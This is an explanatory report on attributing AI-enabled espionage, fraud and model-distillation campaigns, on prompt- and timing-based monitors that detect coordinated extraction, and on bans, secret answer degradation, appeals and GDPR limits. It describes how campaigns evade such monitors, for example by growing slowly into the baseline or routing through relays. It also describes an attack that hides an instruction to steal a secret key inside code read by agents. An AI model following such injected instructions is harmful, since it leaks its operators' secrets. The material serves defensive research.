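Anthropic describes an espionage operation that used Claude to build malware, send phishing emails and sort stolen data. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". The targets included Ukrainian officials, drone manufacturers and European defence bodies. Anthropic considers this consistent with Russian state espionage and with public reports that link the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

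The language is weak evidence on its own, because Russian is also the first language of many criminals and of many people in Ukraine. The targets are better evidence. Few criminals would spend several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system, as this group did. In July, Microsoft had also described the group's method of attacking hotel guests through their Wi-Fi, so investigators could compare Anthropic's records with an outside source. Even so, "consistent with" is more cautious than the "high confidence" that Anthropic expresses about the Chinese laboratories, and the published evidence does not rule out a contractor or an imitator.

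Working hours usually narrow an operator's location to a band of time zones at best. An account active from nine to six Beijing time could belong to an office there, or to one in Singapore, Manila or Perth. If an AI agent runs the account through the night, the activity may show no working hours at all.

A fast pace is good evidence that an attack is automated but poor evidence of who is behind it. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, or roughly one set a minute. AI agents did nearly all the work. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it was seeing the same way of working among state services, criminals and lone individuals, partly because anyone can download the software.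 Anthropic therefore warns that a sophisticated attack is no longer evidence that the attacker is sophisticated.

Although several ShinyHunters affiliates used different tools, Anthropic grouped them into one operation because they had similar approaches and goals, from harvesting passwords to extortion. This is weaker evidence of a link than a shared payment card, since unrelated extortionists follow many of the same steps.

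A fraud case in the same report had firmer links. A company used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps, and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. It renamed components in the code of more than 20 apps so that app stores would not recognise them as related. But it used its employees' own accounts as well as throwaway ones, which would have made the company much easier to identify.

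### The replies and the public evidence

The Chinese government has answered the distillation charges more fully than the accused companies have. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the agencies' allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including Americans, and threatened countermeasures if the US took action against Chinese companies. The ministry had responded similarly to an earlier accusation against Moonshot. According to a note to CSET's translation of that response, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

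Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, and The Edge Singapore reports that Alibaba had no comment. In July, a White House official claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) covered the claim for Forkast.

The ministry mainly addresses whether distillation is wrong and offers no other explanation for the accounts. Neither did the critics who accused Anthropic of hypocrisy in February. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The settlement may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is not evidence about who ran the accounts.

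Outsiders can check very little of the evidence. In February, Anthropic published totals, descriptions and one approximate prompt, but not the metadata, IP addresses or account records it used to identify the laboratories, although it wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It shared technical indicators privately with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Anthropic also has a stake in the findings, since it competes with these laboratories and cited the campaigns to support export controls on chips.

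The agencies' agreement with Anthropic is some reassurance, but they are not a fully independent source, because their advisory draws partly on what AI companies have disclosed and repeats Anthropic's account of MiniMax switching models within 24 hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign, published two days later, names only its Opus models. The agencies may have evidence from elsewhere, but they have not published it. The resemblance between K3's prose and Claude's supports the claim that Moonshot used Claude's answers, though it cannot show which accounts collected them.

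Anthropic published web domains, a server's IP address and app package names for the dating apps, which shows that more disclosure is possible. Other investigators can use these details to look for the same operation in their own records. Anthropic published no comparable list for any of the distillation campaigns.

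## Finding coordinated campaigns in prompts and tool use

If an operator has hidden the payment, network and metadata links between its accounts, the provider can connect them only through their requests. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asks whether prompts alone can expose a distillation campaign in this situation. Each account sends about as much as a typical customer, so the provider has to compare accounts to find evidence.

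### How a prompt-only monitor works

Khilar's monitor examines one week of traffic at a time:

1. A small language model turns each prompt into an embedding.
2. The monitor combines each account's embeddings into a summary of the subjects it asks about.
3. It corrects the summary for what customers in general asked about in the previous four weeks.
4. It looks for a group of accounts that depart from normal in the same direction.
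5. It scores the group, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from past weeks.

To summarise an account, the monitor treats each prompt as an arrow of length 1 and adds up the arrows:

ρ = Σₖ exp(−*i* ω·*x*ₖ).

Here *x*ₖ is the embedding of the account's *k*th prompt, and exp(−*i*θ) denotes an arrow at angle θ. The randomly chosen probe ω determines how far the arrow turns as the subject changes. If an account sends 30 prompts on much the same subject, the arrows line up and their sum has a length of nearly 30. If the subjects vary widely, the arrows mostly cancel and the length is about √30, or 5.5. Each probe picks up only some differences between subjects, so the monitor uses many.

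A long total may only mean that the account asks about something popular. The monitor therefore calculates the account's departure from normal,

*y* = *C*^(−1/2) (ρ − *n*μ) / √*n*,

where *n* is the account's number of prompts, and μ and *C* are the mean and covariance of what a single prompt contributed in the previous four weeks. Subtracting *n*μ removes what an ordinary account of the same size would produce. Multiplying by *C*^(−1/2) gives less weight to common kinds of variation. For an ordinary customer, only noise remains.

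The most robust version of the monitor compares just the directions of these departures. For two accounts, it calculates

*r* = *y*₁·*y*₂ / (|*y*₁| |*y*₂|),

which is 1 if they depart from normal in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. (The monitor first subtracts the week's average departure from every account.) It puts the values for all pairs in a table and leaves out each account's comparison with itself. Otherwise, one customer who asks about nothing but chemistry homework could dominate the result. The table's leading eigenvector then gives each account a weight that reflects how strongly it belongs to the main pattern of agreement. The suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half of the total weight.

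The group's score depends on how tightly its prompts cluster at two scales, one for broad subjects and one for near-duplicates. If the prompts are 20 times as concentrated as independent prompts at the broad scale and twice as concentrated at the fine scale, the score is log(20/2). A high score means the accounts share a subject without repeating the same few prompts. Because the score is a ratio within one group, changes in the number of customers or in overall traffic largely cancel out.

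The comparison with past weeks caused the most trouble. When Khilar used a fixed threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign, instead of the intended 1%. The remedy was to keep updating the threshold from whole past weeks of real traffic. The common shortcut of shuffling prompts or accounts to simulate normal weeks makes normal traffic look less coordinated than it is, because it breaks up innocent groups, such as a class doing the same homework.

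### Results on real conversations

Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from WildChat, sent between April 2023 and April 2024, and treated each scrambled IP address as an account. The final test used 17 later weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design the monitor. Khilar planted campaigns of 50 accounts in these weeks, which together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, or about 33 per account. The main campaign used prompts from MetaMathQA, a public collection of machine-generated maths problems.

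The table shows the share of tests in which each of three versions of the monitor raised an alarm. The direction-only version is the one described above. The original version also uses the size of each account's departure, and the multi-group version scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

| What the week contained | Original | Direction-only | Multi-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
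| Maths campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Maths campaign, half of its prompts ordinary | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign of random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Innocent maths benchmark from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent maths benchmark from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

On the development weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the maths campaigns, so comparing accounts helps a great deal when a campaign concentrates on one subject. It helps much less with broad campaigns, and the original version caught only 1% of those based on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions.

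A false-alarm rate of 2% would mean about one false alarm a year from a single weekly check. The estimate is rough because only two or three of the 17 weeks produced any false alarms. An alarm also flags only part of a campaign. In development, 94% to 100% of the accounts in the flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 6 to 16 of the campaign's 50 accounts (12% to 31%).

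Khilar designed the score on the theory that training data covers a subject without repeating itself, while innocent groups send near-duplicates, but the experiments contradicted this. Including four rephrasings of each problem reduced detection only from 88% to 80%, and problems written by people set off the monitor more often than machine-generated ones. The monitor apparently detects any group that concentrates on a subject few other customers ask about, whatever the reason.

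### Ordinary users also coordinate

Customers often run a standard benchmark to test a model before buying it, and a team may spread the work over several accounts. On the development weeks, Khilar simulated innocent groups running GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from three or ten accounts. These groups set off the original monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. Groups running MMLU, which covers many subjects, set it off in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

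Better software cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose that an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of the weeks without a campaign. If a monitor raises an alarm in a share *P* of campaign weeks, it must do the same in a share *P* of the weeks with the innocent group, because the evidence is identical. Those weeks alone produce false alarms in a share π*P* of all campaign-free weeks. If the provider accepts a false-alarm rate of at most α, then π*P* ≤ α, and so

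*P* ≤ α/π.

If matching innocent groups appear in 10% of weeks, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 10% of such campaigns. To catch half of them, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 5% of weeks. This limit applies to any test that uses the same evidence, so the provider can avoid it only by finding evidence that differs between the two groups, such as payment records.

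The original monitor caught 86% of maths campaigns with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. By the same formula, innocent groups that matched the campaign exactly can have appeared in only about 2% of the weeks. That is plausible for WildChat, which records people using a free chatbot, but a service for businesses, where companies may run benchmarks every day, could have many more such groups. Khilar also found that coordination among ordinary users changes over time. In the development weeks, the strongest pattern of agreement between accounts was 1.14 times as strong as in shuffled data, and in the later weeks it was 2.22 times as strong. Khilar therefore advises providers to measure this coordination in their own traffic first.

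Relays, which pass on real people's prompts, may be the hardest to detect. If a relay's accounts behave just like ordinary accounts, no monitor that uses only prompts can tell them apart. A relay that mixes several people's sessions in one account might still look unusual, but Khilar did not test this.

Campaigns are also harder to detect on large services, where they make up a smaller share of accounts. The 50 planted accounts were 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, but would be only 0.05% of 100,000 customers. When campaigns made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms near the intended rate and caught many campaigns. In a simulated population of 10,000, the original monitor missed every campaign because it selected the wrong accounts to score, even though the true group would still have scored above the threshold.

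Prompts are more useful when the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts. Starting from 30% of them, a search for the most similar accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. This result is somewhat optimistic because the search was given the number of accounts to find. Still, it suggests that a provider could use prompts to extend a cluster first identified through a shared payment card or other metadata.

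### Evasion and its cost

Operators can make a campaign harder to detect by making it look more like ordinary use. The direction-only version is least affected by this, because an account that spends half its time on ordinary requests departs less from normal but in much the same direction.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor learns what is normal from recent traffic, so a campaign that grows slowly enough becomes part of the baseline. When Khilar tested this, detection by the direction-only version fell from 98% to 32%, and the multi-group version detected nothing. Khilar recommends keeping an old, fixed baseline alongside the current one and checking whether the threshold drifts.

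Evasion may also make the stolen data less useful. Khilar trained a small model, which could solve only 3.5% of GSM8K problems, on the prompts and answers that each campaign would collect. With 3,000 prompts, the maths campaign raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. But a different small model, which could already do some of the maths, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts. An operator who only needs to bring out an existing skill can therefore keep a campaign small. The comparison of covert campaigns used only one student model and one benchmark. A relay would avoid the trade-off because its customers supply prompts that are both natural and useful.

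A provider could test for coordination by slowing down a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, the test remains valid even if normal traffic changes. In simulations where the provider had already flagged about half of the campaign, the test caught every campaign that moved its work. However, it also flagged an innocent team with a shared work queue in 82% to 98% of runs, and it takes twelve weeks, which is a long time to wait.

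### Testing a batch of traffic or a single session

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, do not try to find the accounts. Their detector takes a batch of 1,500 prompts, from one account or many, and tests whether the mixture of subjects differs from past traffic. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity within the past prompts) + (average similarity within the new prompts) − 2 × (average similarity between past and new prompts).

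If the three averages are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.29, the result is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29, or 0.06. If both batches come from the same mixture, the expected result is zero. The researchers set the threshold by comparing batches of ordinary prompts with one another, so they need no examples of attacks.

The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught 59% of batches in which 5% of the prompts came from an attacker, 94% when the share was 10%, and all of them when it was 25% or more. The detector needs large batches. In a smaller test with a 5% share, the detection rate fell from 74% for batches of 1,500 prompts to 1% for batches of 100, which contained only five attacker prompts.

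Liu and colleagues drew the past and new ordinary prompts from the same collections, so normal traffic did not change between calibration and testing. When Khilar ran the detector on WildChat's development weeks with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the actual rate was 11.6%, and the detector caught 60% of the maths campaigns. The 0.3% figure is therefore probably far too low for a live service. The detector also flagged 63% of ordinary batches when attackers had written 5% of the reference prompts. It does not indicate which accounts caused an alarm, so investigators have to sort through 1,500 prompts.

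Activity level alone may not distinguish distilling accounts from heavy users, although it would be simpler to check. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, illustrates this with a simulator of customers and attackers, built because no provider has published labelled data of this kind. A typical distilling account has about four sessions a day with 33 requests each, and a typical heavy user has five with 25. Their daily totals are 132 and 125 requests, so a limit on volume would barely separate them. The simulated distiller sends requests at steadier intervals and uses less varied prompts. All these numbers are Lee's assumptions, so they illustrate how the two might overlap but don't measure the actual overlap.

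The simulation also shows why error rates are hard to measure. Lee trained a detector that judges individual sessions and set it to flag 1% of innocent ones. It caught 99% of malicious sessions according to the simulator's true answers, but appeared to catch only 38% when scored against the incomplete and partly wrong labels that a real safety team would have. Lee assumed that reviewers would identify just 10% of distillation sessions, typically after about 90 days. A provider relying on such labels could easily conclude that a good detector was bad, or retrain it to repeat its reviewers' mistakes. Lee left detecting whole campaigns for later work.

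### Linking attacks on separate agents

AI agents leave a record of the tools they use as well as the prompts they receive. Suppose a company has one agent that reviews code and another that answers customers. An attacker hides an instruction to steal a secret key in a piece of code, then sends a reworded version to the customer-service agent. Each agent's own defences may block the attack and treat it as an isolated incident. Park and colleagues built A2FV (Asynchronous Attribution Fingerprint Vectors) to link the two sessions. It runs on a gateway that all the agents' traffic passes through.

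A2FV builds three lists of numbers for each session. The first describes tool use, including which tools the agent called in which order, whether each call succeeded, and what the agent tried after a failure. The second describes timing, such as the gaps between calls, along with the amount of data returned. The third describes the style of the prompt. For two sessions *s* and *t*, A2FV calculates the similarity of each pair of lists and combines the results:

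*K*(*s*, *t*) = 0.6 × tools + 0 × timing + 0.4 × style.

If the similarity is 0.8 for tools and 0.5 for style, the score is 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, regardless of timing. The score is useful for ranking pairs of sessions, but 0.68 does not mean a 68% chance that the same attacker ran both.

Park and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one whose clusters best matched the known campaigns in their test data. The next table shows why timing got a weight of zero.

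| Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.78 |
| Style only | 0.71 |
| Timing only | 0.56 |
| Tools and style, equal weights | 0.83 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.73 |
| Chosen weights (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.82 |

Timing alone was barely better than guessing, and including it on equal terms lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.73. But the test data were synthetic. Language models wrote the prompts, and the test software set the timing. Park and colleagues expect that timing might be more useful in real logs, which contain queues and delays after failures.

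The AUC of 0.82 also leaves out innocent sessions. It measures only how well A2FV distinguishes pairs of attacks from the same campaign from pairs of attacks from different campaigns. The full data contained 2,000 sessions, 70% of them innocent. Of the 1,999,000 possible pairs, only 1,728 were true matches. Two of the 20 pairs that A2FV ranked highest were correct, which is over 100 times better than picking pairs at random, but an analyst would still waste time on the other 18. The researchers therefore recommend filtering out ordinary sessions first, and using A2FV to suggest cases for analysts rather than to block anyone.

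Some of the success came from how the test data assigned writing styles. In the main data, each simulated attacker had a characteristic style. Park and colleagues then generated new sessions in which each attacker used two styles and several attackers shared each style. On the hardest comparisons, where the same attacker wrote differently and different attackers wrote alike, the AUC fell to 0.60. Style alone scored 0.27, worse than guessing, because it matched the wrong pairs. Tool use alone scored 0.69. Tool-use habits therefore seem to persist when style changes, but not strongly enough to identify an attacker.

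A2FV did somewhat better on records from two real agent frameworks, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.71. The attacks in these records were also staged, and nobody has yet tested the method on campaigns by real attackers.

### Timing across accounts

Timing can be much stronger evidence when it relates one account's activity to another's. A2FV checks whether two sessions have a similar rhythm. A follow-up from November, Khilar (2026), *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, checks whether accounts take turns sending requests. An operator with many accounts needs a program to decide which account sends the next request, and this program can leave a pattern even if the prompts look unrelated.

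Suppose that eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and that each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, then moves to another account. The accounts go in and out of use, but never more than eight are busy at once, and the total stays remarkably steady. Khilar measures this with the ratio

*R* = (variance of the total number of active requests) / (sum of the variances for each account).

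For unrelated customers, *R* is about 1. If each of the eight copies is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random, *R* is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2. The variance of the total is then about a fifth of what it would be for 40 independent customers.

The method works best when another alarm has already identified part of the campaign. Starting from 20% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar ranked the other accounts on a test server by how well their timing fitted. After 20 minutes, the AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for several common ways of dividing requests among accounts, and between 0.64 and 0.81 for others. The method also worked on groups planted in three hours of records from a commercial service, and it found two real groups in those records, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relays. Without starting accounts, a search of the same records missed planted groups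 whose accounts took turns in a fixed order.

Some ways of splitting work between accounts can't be detected from timing, because the traffic is statistically identical to that of honest customers. Innocent coordination can also be mistaken for a campaign. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. The method classified it exactly like a campaign that picks accounts at random, and ranked its remaining accounts with an AUC of 1.00.

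## What a match justifies

A provider that finds a match must decide what to do about the accounts involved, some of which may belong to honest customers. The right response depends partly on what share of its flags are correct, and the provider can't work that out from the test's error rates alone.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a campaign. A test with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 of the campaign's accounts and 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged accounts belong to the campaign.

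Most flags are false alarms because innocent accounts outnumber the campaign's by 999 to 1. For 95% of flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 21,000 without the test missing more of the campaign's accounts. But the same test works well on a group that already looks suspicious. If an investigator applies it to 2,000 accounts, half of which belong to the campaign, it flags 900 of the campaign's accounts and 10 others, so 99% of the flags are right.

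A second test can also help. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. If the provider acts only on accounts that both tests flag, it catches 810 of the campaign's accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so 89% of the accounts it acts on belong to the campaign. However, 190 of the campaign's accounts escape instead of 100.

Real signals, like the features that link accounts, are rarely independent. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes resellers who divide a $200 Claude subscription among dozens of people. Such an account is likely to be active day and night, use far more than a typical subscriber and jump between unrelated subjects. All three signs arise because many people share the account, so they are not separate warnings. If 30% of the innocent accounts that fail the first test also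 fail the second, 2,997 innocent accounts fail both, and only 21% of the resulting flags are correct.

### Fixing the tolerable error rate first

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose a way to limit false positives. They studied tools that detect AI-written text, but their method suits any test with an adjustable threshold. An institution first chooses a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate it will accept. It then adjusts each tool to meet the cap on a relevant sample and compares how much AI-written text the tools miss.

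The cap applies to errors rather than scores because the tools' scores are hard to interpret. One tool, GPTZero, wrongly flagged 0.71% of human texts at thresholds of both 0.1 and 0.9. For another, Pangram, the threshold that best separated human from AI text was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A manager who required a score of at least 0.9 would not know what error rate to expect.

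With false positives capped at 0.01%, Pangram missed about 1% of the texts from most of the AI models. GPTZero and a third tool, OriginalityAI, did poorly under that cap but much better when the researchers relaxed it to 1%. The sample contained only 1,992 human texts, so a single error would have exceeded the 0.01% cap. Even a tool that made no errors on this sample could have an actual false-positive rate as high as 0.15%. To support a cap of 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 innocent cases without an error.

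Those cases also have to resemble the people the institution will judge. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh text, and one public detector flagged 81% of the human-written passages. Detectors that the researchers trained on Kazakh ranked texts well, but their thresholds did not work for new human writers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used a better check. It ran detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, so the researchers could count almost any flag as a mistake. An AI provider has no equivalent archive from before distillation began. It could test on customers whose businesses it has verified, although they may behave differently from individual subscribers.

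Someone also has to decide what counts as innocent. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the AI-text detector Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Those flags are correct if the rule forbids any use of AI, and mostly wrong if it allows light editing. Relays raise the same problem. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, their users include students, professors and hobbyists as well as AI companies. A student who reaches Claude through a relay may be breaking Anthropic's rules on access without distilling anything. A test that detects relays would correctly flag the student's access, but it would be wrong if used as a test for distillation. The provider should respond only to the violation it has evidence for.

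### From watching to accusing

A provider can tolerate more mistakes when a response does little harm and is easy to reverse. The table applies this to the example of one million accounts. The caps are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the test still detects 90% of the campaign, though a real test would usually detect less under a stricter cap.

| Response | What an innocent customer may lose | Cap on false positives | Innocent accounts affected | Flags that are right |
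|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Some privacy | 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| Review by a person | More privacy | 0.5% | About 5,000 | 15% |
| Identity check | Anonymity | 0.1% | About 1,000 | 47% |
| Rate limit | Speed, unfinished work | 0.05% | About 500 | 64% |
| Ban | Access, perhaps income | 0.01% | About 100 | 90% |
| Public accusation | Reputation | No cap is enough | – | – |

Watching an account more closely is reasonable even when most flags are wrong. Human review is more intrusive because an employee may read private conversations. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing the roughly 5,900 flags in the second row would also take nearly 1,500 hours.

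A rate limit does the most harm to customers who need high volume. Campaigns usually need more volume than ordinary customers, so a limit can slow a campaign while barely affecting most people flagged by mistake. It is also easy to lift. For someone who depends on anonymity, a temporary rate limit may be milder than an identity check, even though the rate limit comes later in the table.

A provider should not ban an account on a score alone. Even under the 0.01% cap, one in ten accounts banned this way would be innocent, so the provider should look for a different kind of evidence, such as a stolen payment card, and have a person make the decision. It should also count its mistakes over time. If it runs the test every week and the errors fall on different customers each time, it would ban about 5,200 innocent accounts in a year under the same cap.

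A policy's cap on errors cannot justify a public accusation, because the cap describes errors over many cases and an accusation is a single judgment about a named person or company. If the accusation is wrong, a correction rarely undoes the damage. The accuser needs evidence that identifies the source and should publish enough of it for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not publish enough when it named three Chinese laboratories in February 2026.

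Customers who test a relay face a similar choice with lower stakes. A failed test is enough reason to switch to another seller, but accusing the relay of fraud requires evidence as strong as the token counts that exposed the false Llama endpoint.

OpenAI's safeguards against hacking combine several responses. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that uses OpenAI's most capable models for hacking tasks may temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole business may lose access. The business can appeal if it needs access back before a seven-day period ends.

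### Altering answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise US companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. The advice covers "high-confidence" cases, and the provider would not tell the user about the changes, according to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026).

There is a good case for altering the answers instead of banning the account. A banned operator knows immediately that the provider has found the account, and the agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready when it lost its first. An operator who does not notice the altered answers keeps paying for them and may train a model on them. An operator who only suspects them would still have to spend money checking its data.

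But distillers are more likely than honest customers to notice such countermeasures. The agencies report that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect them. Someone who asks Claude to check a contract has no such framework, and may be asking because they cannot judge the answer themselves.

The damage may also fall mainly on legitimate users. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine ways of protecting a model by changing its output, and none gave strong protection with little harm to users. Rewording answers kept them useful to both customers and distillers. Deliberately corrupting answers hurt both groups, but it degraded the answers for users faster than it degraded the training data for distillers. The researchers explain that distillers and customers both want good answers to prompts.

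Some of the people harmed may never have had an account with the provider, such as researchers who use relays or the Moonshot and DeepSeek customers whose questions went to Claude.

Secrecy makes all these mistakes harder to correct. A banned customer can appeal or move to a competitor, but one who gets subtly worse answers may just conclude that the model is poor, or may act on a bad answer. The provider also loses the complaints that would reveal how often its test is wrong. Under the 0.01% cap in the table, about 100 innocent customers would get altered answers and have no reason to report a mistake.

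OpenAI has moved towards telling users when it applies a milder measure. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it redirected some requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 because they looked like hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that legitimate work might be redirected too. At first, only an early version of one program displayed a notice, although the model's name also appeared in request logs. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity". For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows a message when extra checks delay an answer, lets the user choose a faster, weaker model, and promises not to "silently switch models through this control".

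Secretly altering a customer's answers should require stronger evidence than a ban, because the customer has fewer ways to correct a mistake. A provider that does this could limit it to accounts that a person has reviewed, set an end date and let an outside auditor inspect the cases. Rate limits would achieve part of the same aim openly.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 1.45 million in the second half. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The company does not explain the increase there, but one possible reason is that resellers register accounts in bulk.

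In that last period, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, a success rate of about 4% (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025).

These figures do not give the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users never appealed. Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026. If the users who did not appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably far too high, because an operator with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. The true number may lie anywhere between the number overturned and 1.2 million. The totals also combine every reason for a ban, so they do not show how often Anthropic is wrong when it links accounts to a campaign.

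A provider could estimate its rate of wrongful bans much better by having people review a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed. If reviewers found that 20 of 1,000 sampled bans were wrong, the rate would be about 2%. Reviewers would still miss wrongful bans where the records make the account look guilty, such as when an honest customer shares a network with a relay.

A banned user can appeal by logging in to the account and filling in a form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that replies are taking longer than normal. Banned users can still delete their accounts and usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused an organisation for unusual activity, its members can request a review even if their own accounts are in good standing. This matters when a provider acts against a whole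 cluster of accounts, because one person's behaviour can cut off their colleagues.

### What an identity check proves

Anthropic asks some users for a government identity document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations may have to supply a legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, holds the images, and that Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example during an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but the page gives no period. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data. Some users still worry about storage and other uses, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

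Passing the identity check is only modest evidence of innocence. Tom's Hardware, citing the researcher Zilan Qian, reports that resellers have recruited people in lower-income countries to complete the checks in person. The face and document behind each account are then genuine, but the person they belong to may never use the account. Failing the check is weak evidence of guilt, because a blurred photograph or an expired passport can cause a failure. The check is more useful for making large operations harder to run. An operator who needs 5,000 accounts has to find thousands of willing people, while an honest customer has to complete the check only once.

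Anthropic's age check reveals much less. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, another company, Yoti, checks the user's age, deletes the images immediately afterwards, and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. An identity check meant to stop a banned person from returning can't work quite the same way, because someone has to keep a record of the people the provider has banned.

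### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, even if the provider knows that person only by an account number. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or location. Building a behavioural signature of a customer will usually count as profiling, but fingerprinting a model will not. A company has no GDPR rights of its own, although its employees do.

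The GDPR does not prohibit such profiling. A provider can rely on its "legitimate interests", and the regulation's preamble mentions preventing fraud as one. But the provider must show that it needs the data for this purpose and that its interests outweigh those of the people it monitors. It must also tell them what it collects and why. A general notice may be enough, so the provider may not have to reveal each signal to operators who would use that information to avoid detection.

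Article 22 adds protection against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the provider relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Losing a chatbot account may not be significant for a casual user, but it could be for a freelance programmer who depends on it. A token human review does not satisfy the rule. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, because the company had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

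Secretly altering answers would fit badly with these rules. People cannot contest a decision they do not know about, and the GDPR requires fair and transparent processing even when the effects are minor. EU countries can pass laws that restrict some of these rights for purposes such as national security, but advice from US agencies is not such a law.

The GDPR lets a provider keep its signals for as long as the purpose requires, with no fixed limit, but that period is hard to judge when a banned operator might return years later. In 2025 Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep conversations flagged as rule violations for up to two years and safety classifier scores for up to seven. OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for business customers that have its Zero Data Retention arrangement. A provider that keeps less history has less material for linking accounts, so stronger privacy can mean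 more frequent interruptions.

### Sharing signals between companies

If companies compare activity, as the US agencies propose, the GDPR requires each company that receives personal data to have its own legal basis for using it, and usually to inform the people concerned. Article 22 might still apply to a company that supplies only a score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

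Sharing signals between providers also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly bans a customer and three others ban them in response, the customer loses four services because of one error. The first provider may then treat the three bans as confirmation, although they add no new evidence. Providers can reduce this risk by recording where each signal came from, giving it an expiry date and passing on corrections. They can also share details of a campaign, such as its prompt template or server addresses, and leave each recipient to investigate its own accounts.

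### Monitoring and anonymous use

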